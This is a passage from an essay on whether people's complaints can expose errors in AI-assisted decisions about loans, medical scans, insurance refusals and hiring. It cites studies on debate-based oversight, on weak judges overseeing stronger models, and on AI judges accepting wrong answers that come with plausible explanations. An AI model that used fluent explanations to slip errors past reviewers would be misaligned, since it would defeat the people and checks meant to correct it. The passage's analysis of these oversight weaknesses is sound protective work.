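An applicant who sees only the lender's explanation is in the same position as the people who had a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' mistakes in an earlier experiment arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An applicant's own AI assistant could point out that evidence, and a reviewer who read both sides would have something close to a debate. But Carro's debaters were equally capable, whereas an applicant with a free chatbot and a two-page letter would face an organisation that holds the whole file and may have a stronger model.

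The gap in ability between the judge and the system also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 study compared several oversight methods in four games and found that debate worked best at a given gap, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Reviewers face the same difficulty as the people who complain to them. In a small test in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who disagreed with a model tended to defer to it more often on topics at the edge of their field than on those at its centre. Explanations can also mislead automated reviewers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. When given an explanation, the judges accepted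 more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. An organisation could reduce this risk by having reviewers reach a view on the file before they see the system's reasons.

### Which complaints still work

Complaints can remain useful even when nobody outside can follow the reasoning behind a decision, because people can complain about an outcome without understanding the reasoning, and AI assistants can give them some of the expertise they lack. But a fluent explanation may persuade people to drop valid complaints, and reviewers who trust the system may dismiss the rest as noise. Australian officials dismissed correct complaints about Robodebt even though it relied on simple averaging. How useful complaints are depends on the kind of decision.

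Complaints work well when the outcome itself shows the error. A living person who is recorded as dead knows the record is wrong, whatever explanation she is given, and a reviewer can confirm it with a document or a visit. Hardly anyone complains of being recorded as dead unless it has happened, so an organisation that sorts complaints by what they allege will find most of these justified, however accurate its system becomes. The remaining obstacles, such as hassle, silence and unanswered telephones, affect every complaint channel.

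Complaints can still work when an error shows later, but they need more support. The patient with advanced cancer now has the kind of feedback that let Jones's participants recognise a bad adviser, so the reassuring explanation from a year earlier is less likely to convince her. Yet the medical studies suggest that only a few per cent of such victims complain, mostly after severe harm. By then the software may have misread many other scans, and the hospital may have replaced it. The hospital can trace the error only if it has kept the scan, the result and the software version. A patient's AI assistant could help her recognise that an earlier scan should be checked again, which is perhaps the most useful thing it could do for complaint channels.

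Sceptics are mostly right that an individual complaint about a refused treatment or loan is a poor way to detect an error, because the person never finds out what would have happened if the request had been approved. An important exception is a refusal that breaks a written rule, as some Medicare Advantage refusals did. An AI assistant could spot this for the patient by comparing the refusal letter with the rules. If the refusal rests on a prediction, only a comparison between many people can test it. An insurer could compare refused patients with similar patients whose treatment it approved, and a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Complaints can suggest which refusals to test first.

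Without an agreed standard, complaints can't show that a decision was wrong, and better arguments don't help much. An applicant's assistant could write a persuasive case that she fits the company's culture, and the employer's assistant could write an equally persuasive reply. Complaints can still reveal inconsistency, for example when two applicants gave nearly the same answers and received very different scores. They also show that many people reject the standard, which is an issue for whoever chose it.
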